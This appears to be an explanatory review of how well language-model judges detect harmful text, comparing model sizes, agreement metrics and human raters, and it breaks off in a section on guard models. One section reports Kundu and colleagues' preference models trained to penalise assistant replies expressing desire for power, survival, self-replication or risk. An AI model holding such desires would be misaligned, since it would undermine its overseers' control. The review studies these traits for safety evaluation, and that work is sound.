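# How well language models judge harmful behaviour, by model size and against human raters

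## What it means for a language model to judge harm

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants are language models with further training in following instructions. Developers and researchers now use language models to decide whether a piece of text is harmful, a job that people used to do. A model used this way is called a judge. Its verdicts can be used to label training data for other models, filter out replies, or produce the scores in published safety tests.

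Much of the appeal of using a model to judge harm is that it costs less than paying people. *HRLAIF* (2024), a study of training on model-made labels, reported that having GPT-3.5-turbo label nine responses to one prompt cost 0.32 yuan. Having three people label a single pair of responses cost 6.3 yuan, and nine responses make 36 pairs. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, estimated that model labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. People are also slow, and reading threats, slurs and instructions for violence all day can distress them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the related work of provoking models into harmful replies as "rather unsavory".

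Researchers already use language models in place of human raters, often after a fairly small check. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses a vote of three models to decide whether each response is harmful. The researchers compared 200 of these votes per language with human labels, found about 94% agreement, and then used the vote to label everything else. Whether that was a good idea depends on what question the models answered and how much 94% agreement shows about the quality of their labels.

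### Four questions about one exchange

Bai and colleagues describe a user who asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. In one reply, the assistant recommends a fictitious app called VeryEasyHack. In another, it explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, advises against it and mentions possible legal trouble. A researcher can ask a judge four different questions about this exchange.

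In a pairwise comparison, the model picks the less harmful of two replies, and random guessing is right 50% of the time. The researcher labels the replies A and B and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters. Bai and colleagues used 438 such pairs, covering helpfulness and honesty as well as harm.

In a yes-or-no test, the judge sees one reply and says whether it is harmful. Random guessing scores 50%, but a judge that always gives the more common answer can do better. If 90% of the replies are harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless scores 90%. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing their set of 254 conversations between harmful and ethical behaviour. The wording of the question also affects what counts as harmful. Under the prompt in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, incoherent replies and refusals count as safe, which is reasonable for a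 study of harmful content but would be odd for a study of whether an assistant is useful.

Judging harm can mean identifying what kind of harm it is. The VeryEasyHack reply, for example, might be labelled as hacking or illegal activity. Bai and colleagues wrote 287 questions whose answer choices were the nine labels crowdworkers had used most, so random guessing scores about 11%.

Judging harm can mean rating how harmful something is. In related experiments, crowdworkers rated from 0 to 4 how successful they had been in getting a model to produce something harmful. Picking one of the five points at random would match the human rating 20% of the time. Counting only exact matches is harsh, because answering 3 when the person chose 4 is treated as just as wrong as answering 0. Researchers often report a correlation instead, which averages zero for random guesses, or the average squared distance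 between the two scores. Bai and colleagues also warn that workers may use the scale differently, so one person's 2 may be another's 3.

These questions have different uses. A filter must either block or allow each reply, and comparing two replies isn't enough to decide that, since the less harmful one may still be terrible. Studies often convert answers to one question into answers to another. *Chain of Risk* (2026), which examines models that write out their reasoning, collects severity scores from 1 to 5 and then uses a threshold to convert them into verdicts of safe or unsafe.

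The simplest way to turn a model into a judge is to prompt it, either zero-shot (with no worked examples) or few-shot (with a handful). The prompt may ask for a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict. A prompted judge may be a base model, which has only learned to predict text, or one that has also had instruction training. The alternative is to use a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which is trained specifically to sort prompts or responses into safe and unsafe. In self-evaluation, a model judges outputs that it or another copy of it produced.

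### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose people have labelled 200 replies, 40 of them as harmful, and a judge answers the yes/no question for each. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 30 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false positives, FP) | 50 |
| Judge: harmless | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 140 (true negatives, TN) | 150 |
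| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Five common measures come out of this table.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all verdicts that match the label | (TP + TN) / total | 170 / 200 = 0.85 |
| Precision: share of flagged replies that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 30 / 50 = 0.60 |
| Recall: share of harmful replies that the judge flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 30 / 40 = 0.75 |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67 |
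| Cohen's kappa: agreement corrected for chance | (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) | (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.57 |

The expected agreement in the last row is how often the judge and people would agree by chance. The judge labels 25% of replies harmful, and people label 20% harmful. If their labels were unrelated, both would label a reply harmful 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of the time and harmless 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the time, for a total agreement of 65%. Kappa is the observed agreement above 65% divided by the remaining 35%, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

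Accuracy alone makes this judge look better than it is. A judge that called all 200 replies harmless would have an accuracy of 0.80, only five points lower, but its recall and kappa would be zero. Precision and recall also matter to different people, because a filter with low precision blocks harmless replies and annoys users, while one with low recall lets harmful replies through.

In real studies, raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges from different companies agreed on 95.2% of verdicts about unsafe compliance, yet kappa was 0.67. Unsafe replies were rare, so chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement. The 94% agreement in *When Safety Speaks a Language* is a stronger result because that sample held equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, which puts chance agreement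 at 50% and kappa at about 0.88. Agreement was weaker in *MHSafeEval* (2026), which studied harmful replies from model counsellors. Its judge agreed with two experts 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, but kappa was between 0.327 and 0.387. The paper describes this as strong alignment, which seems generous for kappa values that low.

Kappa also depends on the question asked. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found higher agreement between its judge and human raters on safe/unsafe verdicts (kappa from 0.81 to 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi) than on graded scores. None of these measures assesses the probability a judge gives for its verdict. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the judge is right, and an accurate judge can be badly calibrated.

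### Three standards of human-level performance

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is no accepted cut-off for deciding whether a judge with an F1 of, for example, 0.67 can replace a person. A human rater wouldn't score 1.0 against the majority either, since raters disagree with one another. Studies that claim human-level judging have dealt with the lack of a cut-off in three ways, and their claims mean quite different things.

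Under the rater standard, a judge should agree with a human majority, or with the other raters, as often as a single human rater does. *Chain of Risk* offers a simple version. On 80 samples with three human raters, agreement between judges and people matched or exceeded agreement among the people on every measure reported. Calderon and colleagues turn the idea into a statistical test:

1. Leave out one rater and, for each item, work out how well that rater and the model each agree with the remaining raters.
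2. Find the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the missing rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher, after subtracting a small allowance from the human's share because human labels cost more.
4. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

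This version needs the same people to label all the items, which many datasets can't offer. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) instead draw three human labels per item, swap one for the model's label, and check how much agreement within the panel falls. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works with more than two raters. To pass, a model may lower agreement by no more than 10% of the existing human disagreement. On DICES-350, a set of conversations rated for safety, human agreement was only 0.20, so alpha could fall by at most 0.08. Four of the eleven text judges passed with their best prompts when tested against the whole pool of raters, but only Google's Gemma-3-12B also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. No judge passed on a hate-speech dataset.

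The preference-model standard gives a prompted judge and a preference model the same pairs of responses and compares their accuracy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses, and a preference model (also called a reward model) learns to score the chosen responses higher. Training minimises −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ is the score of the chosen response, s₂ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers then train an assistant to earn high scores. Bai and colleagues made this comparison between prompted judges and preference models, using preference models trained on several hundred thousand human choices.

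Finally, the training standard assesses the assistant trained on a judge's verdicts rather than the individual verdicts. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a feedback model makes some or all of the choices that people make in RLHF. Constitutional AI, an early example, uses a written list of principles to guide the choices about harm. The judge meets the standard if people find the resulting assistant at least as harmless as one trained on human choices.

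A judge can meet one standard and miss another, as Lee and colleagues' results show most clearly. A preference model trained on AI labels picked the response that people preferred in 69.7% of held-out harmlessness pairs, against 72.1% for one trained on human labels. But people rated 88% of replies from the assistant trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% from the one trained on human labels. This may partly be because the test favoured the human-trained preference model, whose training and test labels came from the same source. Lee and colleagues also found that many responses were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. Errors on such pairs lower a judge's accuracy but probably do little damage to the assistant trained on its labels.

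Conversely, a judge that is wrong on 5% of texts could easily pass an agreement test, even if all of those texts are dangerous instructions in a polite tone. An assistant trained on its verdicts would then be rewarded for such replies and may learn to produce more of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists bias and overconfidence in the judge among the problems that can distort training in this way.

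The rater and preference-model standards can give different results because they depend on who decides the correct answers. Bai and colleagues ranked their test pairs themselves, and for some of the harder pairs they counted an evasive reply as the wrong choice. The crowdworkers whose choices trained the preference models had probably rewarded evasiveness. A judge that dislikes evasive replies could therefore beat the preference model on this test and still disagree with the crowdworkers.

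### Why parameter count is a rough guide

Studies of whether bigger models judge harm better usually measure size by parameter count, the number of learned weights in a model. A 7B model has seven billion weights. Parameter count is a decent proxy for capability within a size series, a set of models from one family that are trained alike and differ mainly in parameter count. It is a much weaker proxy across families.

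Models of similar size can judge harm differently, partly because their training data and methods differ. On ConvAbuse, a dataset of abuse in conversations with AI systems, Omar and colleagues measured agreement of 0.72 among human raters. Agreement was 0.70 when they swapped in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for a human rater, but 0.58 with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has about the same number of parameters. The larger Qwen3-14B did worse than Qwen3-8B, at 0.65. Instruction training also changes a model without changing its size. Bai and colleagues used base models for multiple-choice labels but switched to a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when they wanted written reasoning, because its reasoning was typically better.

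Size is harder to define for mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many sub-networks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them, so its active parameter count is much smaller than its total. Two of the three voters in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-30B, have similar total counts, but Gemma uses all its parameters on every word while Qwen3-30B uses roughly three billion. It is not obvious whether a chart of model size should show the total or the active count.

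Many commercial models have no published size. Omar and colleagues list sizes for their 11 open models but none for the seven commercial ones. Lee and colleagues at Google identify their PaLM 2 judges only as XS, S and L. When choosing between summaries, these judges matched human preferences 62.7%, 73.8% and 78.0% of the time, respectively. Agreement rose with size, but the labels don't show whether S has twice as many parameters as XS or twenty times as many.

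## Prompted models of increasing size

In December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an early comparison of prompted judges by size. They wanted to train an assistant on harm labels written by a model, so they first checked whether models could tell harmful behaviour from harmless. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on four sets of questions and found that more capable models did better. They reported the scores by size only in graphs, so the trend is clearer than the exact gain from one size to the next.

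### The four test sets

The oldest questions come from an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Askell, Bai and colleagues wrote 221 conversations that each end in two possible replies, and chose the better reply themselves. About fifty conversations each cover helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a category called "other", so only about a quarter of the set concerns harm.

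Askell and colleagues calculated how much the user's question raised the probability of each reply, log[P(reply | question) / P(reply)], instead of asking their models for a verdict. They marked a model correct if the better reply had the higher value. Dividing by P(reply) helps when one reply is much longer than the other. Their seven models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones did somewhat better. Accuracy was higher, and rose faster with size, when the researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before the question. Accuracy improved even on harm, although none of the samples showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

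Bai and colleagues reported that by the end of 2022, models could pick the better reply on these 221 questions "well over 90%" of the time. They don't state in the text at what size models passed 90%. That percentage also covers all four categories, so a model that got 80% of the harm questions right and 96% of the others would still score 92%.

Since the old questions had become too easy, Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harm, and combined the old and new questions into a set of 438. The combined score is hard to interpret because a model could get 58% on the new questions, only a little better than chance, and still look like a decent judge with 75% overall if it got 92% on the old ones.

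The third set has 254 whole conversations, and the model judges whether the assistant in each one behaved harmfully or ethically. The conversations came from experiments in which crowdworkers tried to provoke an assistant into bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues kept a conversation only if the crowdworker and an independent reviewer both gave it the lowest possible harm score or both gave it the highest. This makes the labels reliable, but it excludes conversations on which the two people disagreed or chose a middling score, which a judge used as a filter would also have to handle. The human in the conversation is usually behaving badly, but the model has to judge only the assistant. Bai and colleagues suspected that this made the task harder for small models and for models given no worked examples.

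In the fourth set, the model reads one of 287 harmful conversations and picks the kind of harm from nine labels. Crowdworkers again supplied the correct answers. Some conversations probably fit more than one label, and without a second person's answers it is hard to say what score a careful human would get.

| Test set | Questions | Random guessing | Who decided the right answer | 95% margin at 75% accuracy |
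|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 221 | 50% | Researchers | ±5.7 points |
| Harder comparisons | 217 | 50% | Researchers | ±5.8 points |
| Both combined | 438 | 50% | Researchers | ±4.1 points |
| Harmful or ethical | 254 | 50% | Crowdworker and reviewer | ±5.3 points |
| Kind of harm | 287 | 11% | Crowdworkers | ±5.0 points |

### The comparison was with preference models

Bai and colleagues' main graph plots accuracy on the 438 combined questions against parameter count. It compares preference models, which pick the reply they score higher, with prompted models, which answer a multiple-choice question. Some of the prompted models wrote out their reasoning first, which significantly raised accuracy for the larger ones. Averaging over five samples of reasoning raised accuracy slightly further.

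From these trends, Bai and colleagues predicted that prompted models larger than 52B, the largest size they tested, would be competitive with preference models. This extrapolation assumes that the prompted models would keep improving and that the preference models wouldn't improve just as quickly.

Elsewhere, Bai and colleagues go further, suggesting that large models "may already be approaching the performance of crowdworkers" at spotting harm. The graph doesn't show this, because it has no score for crowdworkers, and a preference model is an imperfect substitute for a crowdworker. It can be worse than a typical crowdworker because it learned their choices imperfectly, or better because training on many people's choices averages out individual mistakes. The preference models had also probably learned to favour evasive replies, which are marked wrong on some of the harder questions, so matching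 them on those questions isn't much of an achievement.

The 254 conversations do have human labels, but these can't show how models compare with human raters either. Bai and colleagues kept only conversations on which two people had agreed, so those two people would score 100% by construction, and a model could at best tie with them.

### How much of a difference could be luck

A different set of 438 questions would have produced slightly different scores. The usual 95% margin for an accuracy p on n questions is

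1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 75% accuracy on 438 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 438), or about 4.1 percentage points. A measured score of 75% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 71% to 79%.

When two models answer the same 438 questions, the margin of error on the gap between their scores depends on how many questions only one of them got right. For example, if a 13B model scores 72%, a 52B model scores 75%, and only one of them got the right answer on 88 questions (20%), the margin is about 1.96 × √88 / 438, or 4.2 points, so the three-point gap could easily be luck. With only 44 such questions, the margin would be 3.0 points and the same gap would be borderline.

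A rise of ten points or more from a small model to a large one is therefore well outside the margin of error, and the general finding that large models beat small ones holds. Gaps of two or three points usually fall within the margin, whether they are between neighbouring sizes or between the largest prompted judge and the preference model. So do small gains from averaging several samples. On the fifty or so original questions about harm, the margin at 90% accuracy is about eight points, so those results support very few conclusions about neighbouring sizes.

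Errors of this kind matter even more for the extrapolation. If accuracy rises by five points each time model size quadruples, an error of four points in the gap between the two lines would change the size at which they meet by a factor of about three. A predicted crossing at 100B could be at 33B or 300B. "Larger than 52B" is a reasonable reading of the trend, but it would be a mistake to treat 52B as a threshold.

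### Worked examples made up for missing parameters

A more recent study does report its results by model size. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification across sizes*, Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 models at 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B on texts about mental health. They started with 15,869 posts by people describing stress, depression and similar problems. GPT-3.5 rewrote each post as a hopeful version labelled safe, a despairing version labelled borderline, and an unsafe version containing one of six kinds of harm. Each rewrite briefly describes a scene, such as a person crying on the floor beside crushed pills.

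In the first task, the judge sorted texts into safe, borderline and unsafe, so random guessing would score 33%. In the second, it had to recognise a text as unsafe and then name the kind of harm. The researchers ran the second task once on all six kinds, with 30 texts each. They repeated it five times, with 100 texts each, on the three kinds with the most data: drugs, suicide and self-harm, and violence and hate.

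| Task and prompt | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, borderline or unsafe, zero-shot | 49.5% | 50.9% | 48.7% | 66.1% |
| Safe, borderline or unsafe, few-shot | 80.3% | 78.0% | 80.6% | 87.4% |
| Six kinds of harm, zero-shot | 0% | 29.0% | 43.2% | 58.2% |
| Six kinds of harm, few-shot | 20.6% | 48.6% | 67.2% | 73.5% |
| Three kinds of harm, zero-shot | 0% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 65.9% |
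| Three kinds of harm, few-shot | 33.3% | 64.7% | 75.7% | 83.9% |

On the simpler task, the 1B, 3B and 8B models all scored about 50% without examples, and only the 70B model did clearly better. Adding three examples per label raised the score of each of the three smaller models by about 30 points. The 1B model with examples scored 14 points higher than the 70B model without them.

One likely reason is that the researchers made up the "borderline" category for this dataset, so a model can't know where they drew the line until it sees some examples. Some of what looks like poor judgement in a small zero-shot judge may be ignorance of the rules, which could also affect a human rater who hadn't read the instructions.

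Size mattered more for naming the kind of harm, although the averages don't show some odd behaviour. The 1B model scored 0% zero-shot, which is worse than guessing, probably because it called every text safe or failed to answer in the required format. With examples, it got 100% of the suicide texts right and 0% of the drug and violence texts, the same result as answering "suicide and self-harm" every time. Its average of 33.3% therefore shows no ability to tell these three kinds of harm apart.

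In the five-run test with examples, nearly all of the 70B model's eight-point average lead over the 8B model came from violence and hate, where it scored 85.7% against 63.5%. It led by only 1.6 points on drugs and 0.9 points on suicide. The 3B model scored 90.3% on the violence and hate texts, better than either. Pinzuti and colleagues argue that reversals like this reflect real differences in how models react to particular content. That is plausible for the violence result, given the five runs, but less convincing for the single run on six kinds, because the margin of error on 30 texts at 50% accuracy is about 18 points.

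Some of the labels are questionable. One worked example in the prompt describes a person sitting alone, trembling, with a gun in their lap, and is labelled "guns and illegal weapons". Another describes a person reaching for a gun in a moment of desperation, and is labelled "suicide and self-harm". Even the 70B model with examples labelled only 40% of the gun texts correctly, and more parameters seem unlikely to fix this.

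Pinzuti and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1B model, training it further on labelled examples from their dataset. Its average on the three common kinds of harm rose to 86%. With a standard deviation of seven points across runs, this is indistinguishable from the 70B model's 83.9%, and the small model needed less than 2 GB of graphics memory. The comparison somewhat favours the small model because they did not fine-tune the 70B one. DistilBERT, a compact text classifier from 2019, also averaged about 84% after training on the same dataset. Since a classifier that old can match a 70B model, high scores on this task probably depend more on learning patterns specific to the dataset than on understanding harm.

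The study's main weakness is that GPT-3.5 wrote the texts and determined their labels, and no human raters checked them. The scores therefore measure how well Llama models recover GPT-3.5's labels. Pinzuti and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may contain stylistic clues that a model could exploit. The four models also differ in more than size. They come from three releases (Llama 3.2 for the two smallest, 3.1 for the 8B and 3.3 for the 70B), so some of the 70B model's lead could come from newer training.

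### Thirty-seven judges and one annotator

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) used human labels and compared many more judges. They tested 37 chat models, from well under 1B to 70B, along with commercial models of unpublished size. Their 534 items fall into eight sets. In six, the judge decides whether a reply contains something undesirable, such as harmful advice, help with a crime, malicious code or personal information. The other two involve judging whether a statement is true and whether two statements mean the same thing. One person labelled every item, and there are roughly equal numbers of positive and negative cases.

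The researchers first asked each model for verdicts in a simple machine-readable format and removed models that got the format right less than 90% of the time. This eliminated nearly every model of 1.5B parameters or less before the researchers checked whether the verdicts were correct. They then tested the remaining 30 models on about 30 items from each set, with five different prompts. Models of up to 9B needed an average F1 of 0.85 to stay in, while larger and commercial models needed more than 0.9. The threshold was lower for small models because they are cheaper and faster.

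Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was the only model of 8B or less to pass. The final twelve included Qwen2.5 at 14B and 32B, the 32B reasoning model QwQ and Llama 3.3 at 70B. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best score on the full set, with an F1 of 0.96. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that several models of 32B or more, and a few smaller ones such as Qwen2.5-14B, align strongly with human judgement.

The 32B figure supports only limited conclusions. Only three of the finalists are open models of that size or larger, and two of those come from Alibaba. Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with 46.7B parameters in total, failed the accuracy test that Qwen2.5-14B passed. Biskupski and Kleber also excluded some models for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They removed DeepSeek-R1 at 32B because it was slow, and they couldn't test three of OpenAI's reasoning models properly because content filters blocked the questions.

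Passing the first round doesn't mean a model scored higher than those that were cut. Google's Gemma 2 passed at 9B and was cut at 27B, but the 9B version had a lower threshold, so the 27B version may well have scored higher. The first round also used only about 240 items. If F1 varies roughly as accuracy does, the margin of error at 0.9 is nearly four points, so a model that just missed the threshold could be as good as one that just met it.

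Judges also sometimes fail to give a usable verdict. With the longest prompt, models of up to 32B produced the right format on only 74% to 85% of the items about jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Llama 3.3 at 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful material. Biskupski and Kleber weighted their average F1 by the number of usable answers, which suggests that badly formatted answers were left out of the score instead of counted as mistakes. Someone running a safety filter would still have to handle unusable replies, so an F1 based only on usable answers makes a judge look more useful than it is.

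A judge can also reach a correct verdict with a poor understanding of the question. Biskupski and Kleber read the explanations that three of the judges gave and rated up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and QwQ as high quality, against 80% to 86% for Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, a user asked how to steal valuable art, and the assistant said that this was illegal and advised against it. Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged the reply harmless, but criticised it for not completely avoiding an explanation of how to identify valuable works, although the reply contained no such explanation. A small judge that reaches correct verdicts through faulty reasoning may do worse on less obvious cases.

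Most of these cases were also fairly obvious. Every item was in English with a yes-or-no answer, and none involved a long conversation. The human judgements all came from one annotator, so it is unclear whether another person would have scored above or below an F1 of 0.96.

Biskupski and Kleber's results can't be compared directly with other tests, even for the same model. QwQ scored above 0.9 in their study, but in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) it matched human safety labels only 79% of the time. That was still the best result of the three judges tested, ahead of DeepSeek-V3 at 69% and an older version of GPT-4 at 62%. DeepSeek-V3 has 671B parameters, about twenty times as many as QwQ, although it uses only 37B of them at a time.

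### Larger judges that were no better

Those three models come from different companies, so differences in training could explain the result. Size sometimes fails to help even within one family, which is more surprising. On abusive conversations, for example, Omar and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B did worse than Qwen3-8B. A judge's strictness may matter more than its size in such cases. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, found that ready-made open models were worse than leading commercial ones at assessing how chatbots treat vulnerable users.

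Keeman and Keeman blame the open models' disposition rather than a lack of capability. A lenient judge might be able to tell a bad reply from a good one and still pass both. More parameters would make it better at telling them apart, but not necessarily stricter.

The commercial judges differed in strictness too. Keeman and Keeman gave three of them the same instructions and the same 3,000 messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching chats. Among replies to users in crisis, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 30.8% as failures, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged only 9.7%. A psychologist also rated 173 of the messages, and Gemini's scores for handling a crisis were on average 1.89 points more generous than the psychologist's on a scale from 0 to 5. The exact number deserves some caution because it relies on a single psychologist who had helped design the test, but a gap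 of nearly two points is large.

If strictness is the problem, further training should help without making the model larger. Keeman and Keeman fine-tuned a 26B Gemma model on ratings they had corrected using the psychologist's scores. The model's agreement with those ratings on whether a user was in crisis rose from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.82. Some of that gain is unsurprising, since they tested the model against the same kind of ratings it had learned from.

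Larger judges aren't reliably more consistent. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much verdicts change when someone rewords the prompt, compared Qwen3 at 8B, 14B and 32B and found no consistent gain from the fourfold increase in size. Its tasks were general ones, such as judging whether an answer is factual or relevant, so the result may not carry over to judging harm. Biskupski and Kleber repeated each question five times without rewording it, and some of their smaller judges were slightly more consistent than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 at 70B, though a judge can be consistent by repeating the same mistake.

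### Whether smaller models have caught up since 2022

Recognising plainly harmful text probably takes fewer parameters now than it did in 2022. Bai and colleagues expected prompted judges to need more than 52B parameters to compete with a preference model. In Biskupski and Kleber's first round, Qwen2.5-7B reached an F1 of at least 0.85, and Qwen2.5-14B did well enough for them to recommend it as a lightweight judge. But this comparison doesn't show that the size needed has fallen, because Biskupski and Kleber's test was easier. Many of their questions were about whether a reply helps someone commit a crime, while Bai and colleagues' were about subtle harm.

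There is better evidence that models of a given size can improve. The largest model in both Anthropic papers had 52B parameters, yet Bai and colleagues wrote in 2022 that models could "now" get well over 90% of the 2021 questions right. In the meantime, they had improved their models' initial training and had also begun presenting comparisons as multiple-choice questions, so better training may not explain the whole gain.

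In 2025, an 8B Llama model without examples in its prompt still sorted only 49% of texts correctly into three groups, and a 70B model sorted 66% correctly. So despite the Qwen results, a 7B or 14B model may not be enough for that task, at least without a few examples in the prompt.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run because Bai and colleagues published all their questions. Researchers could give the 438 comparisons to current models of increasing size, in the original multiple-choice format, and find the smallest one that matches the old 52B model's score. They should report the 217 harder questions separately, since the older ones leave little room for improvement. Both sets have been public for years, so researchers would also need to check whether the newer models saw them in training. New questions of similar difficulty would help with that.

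## Models trained as judges: preference models and safety classifiers

Training adjusts a judge's weights until its verdicts match the labels on thousands of examples, so it doesn't have to get its definition of harm from a few lines of instructions, as a prompted judge does. A small model can often learn one fixed rule this way, even if it would apply the same rule badly from a written description. Pinzuti and colleagues' 1B model, for instance, went from 0% to 86% at naming three kinds of harm after fine-tuning.

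Parameter count should therefore matter less for trained judges than for prompted ones, at least on texts similar to the training examples. Tests of guard models mostly support this, but an older experiment with preference models seems to contradict it.

### Preference models from 6.4B to 175B

At Anthropic, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained preference models to mark down replies in which an assistant expresses a desire for power, survival or self-replication, a taste for risk, or an insistence on its own identity. They made the training labels in three steps:

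1. A language model wrote nearly 20,000 questions about each of the five traits, such as "How would you like to become more influential?"
2. A 6.4B assistant, partly trained with RLHF to be helpful, wrote two replies to each question.
3. A 175B base model, acting as the feedback model, read both replies and a principle, such as preferring the reply with less desire for power and control. It then gave a probability that each reply was the better one.

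Kundu and colleagues trained preference models of 6.4B, 13B, 22B, 52B and 175B on these same labels. This kind of training minimises the loss −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), where p is the feedback model's probability for reply A and d is A's score minus B's. The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p. If the feedback model gave A a probability of 60%, the ideal d is therefore about 0.4, and a much larger d increases the loss.

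They tested the models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions each. A typical question asks whether the assistant would say it ought to reshape the world to suit its own goals, and the answers are yes and no. The preference model is right if it scores the harmless answer higher. Random guessing gets 50%, or 45% on the survival questions, some of which have more than two answers.

Kundu and colleagues found that accuracy jumped somewhere between 52B and 175B parameters rather than rising steadily with size. The jump mattered less for survival, power and risk-seeking, on which the 52B model already did reasonably well. That model lagged on the other traits, which include wanting to keep one's options open and being uncomfortable with a lack of power.

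The preference models also did better when a smaller assistant wrote the replies. Kundu and colleagues repeated the training with replies from 22B and 175B assistants, keeping the questions, principles and feedback model the same. The 175B preference model did best with replies from the 6.4B assistant, and no preference model became very accurate with replies from the 175B assistant.

Kundu and colleagues tentatively suggest that two replies from a small assistant differ more in meaning, so a choice between them reveals something about the trait. Two replies from a large assistant may differ mainly in phrasing, and a preference model could then learn irrelevant patterns. Making the 175B assistant's replies more random barely helped, perhaps because it varied the wording and not the content.

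### Whether five sizes can show a sudden transition

Kundu and colleagues call the jump a "phase transition" and conclude that detecting these traits "necessarily requires" more capable models. Random variation in the questions probably doesn't explain the jump. With 1,000 questions in a set, the margin of error at 75% accuracy is less than three points, and it is smaller for an average over nine sets.

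The spacing of the model sizes is a bigger problem. There is no model between 52B and 175B, a 3.4-fold gap and the widest of the four. This gap covers 37% of the distance from 6.4B to 175B on a logarithmic scale, so a perfectly steady rise would put 37% of the total gain there. The measured rise was more uneven than that, but the five points would be the same whether accuracy jumped at 60B or climbed gradually from 52B to 175B.

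Accuracy can also make gradual progress look sudden, because it counts only which answer gets the higher score. If a model halves the wrong answer's lead on every question, its accuracy doesn't change until a slight further improvement puts the right answer ahead. The average difference between the two scores would show both improvements.

Another possible explanation is the format of the test. The preference models learned from full replies, but most of the test questions have one-word answers. The survival questions can have longer answers, and survival was the trait the preference models detected most easily. Some of the 175B model's gain may therefore come from being better at applying what it learned from full replies to a "yes" or "no", which has little to do with recognising a desire for power.

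The jump also depends on the training data, since it disappeared when the replies came from the 175B assistant. A different set of training replies might have produced the jump at a smaller model size. To find out whether there is a real threshold, researchers would need to test several sizes between 52B and 175B, with repeated training runs at each. The existing results show that a 175B preference model was much better than a 52B one when both learned from these labels, but they don't show that smaller models can't do the task.

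### Ordinary harm and the choice of principle

Kundu and colleagues also tested the preference models on more ordinary harm, using 500 pairs of replies. Four crowdworkers had agreed on which reply in each pair was more harmless, so the set leaves out disputed cases. Accuracy fell as the trait-trained models grew, but the 175B version still beat a preference model trained only on helpfulness.

This makes sense if the larger models learned the rule in their labels better, because that rule wasn't about ordinary harm. One of the four principles about power favours an assistant that is "obedient and happy to follow the directions of others". A model that learned this well might give a higher score to a reply that goes along with a dangerous request.

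The principles can't be the whole explanation. Kundu and colleagues kept the same questions and replies but had the feedback model choose using nine general principles about what is good for humanity. The resulting preference models were more accurate on ordinary harm, but their accuracy changed with size in a similar way. The narrow range of training questions probably contributed too, since the models improved again when the researchers used 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits.

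Even the small good-for-humanity models recognised ordinary harm rather well, but only the 175B versions were effective on the trait questions. A small model can apparently learn a broad preference for harmless replies without learning finer distinctions.

The 175B model trained on the wider questions beat a 175B preference model trained on human choices. That is impressive for a preference model whose training pairs no person had labelled. The comparison may be a little unfair to the human-trained model, because it had also learned to reward helpfulness, which often conflicts with harmlessness.

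### Guard models released in several sizes

Guard models give a cleaner view of size, because developers have released several families in which each size has the same training data. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes guards of 2B, 9B and 27B. The team generated most of the examples with language models, had three people rate each one, and trained the guards on 10,500 of them. The guard reads a text and one safety principle, then answers yes if the text breaks the principle. Its estimated probability of a violation is

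P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

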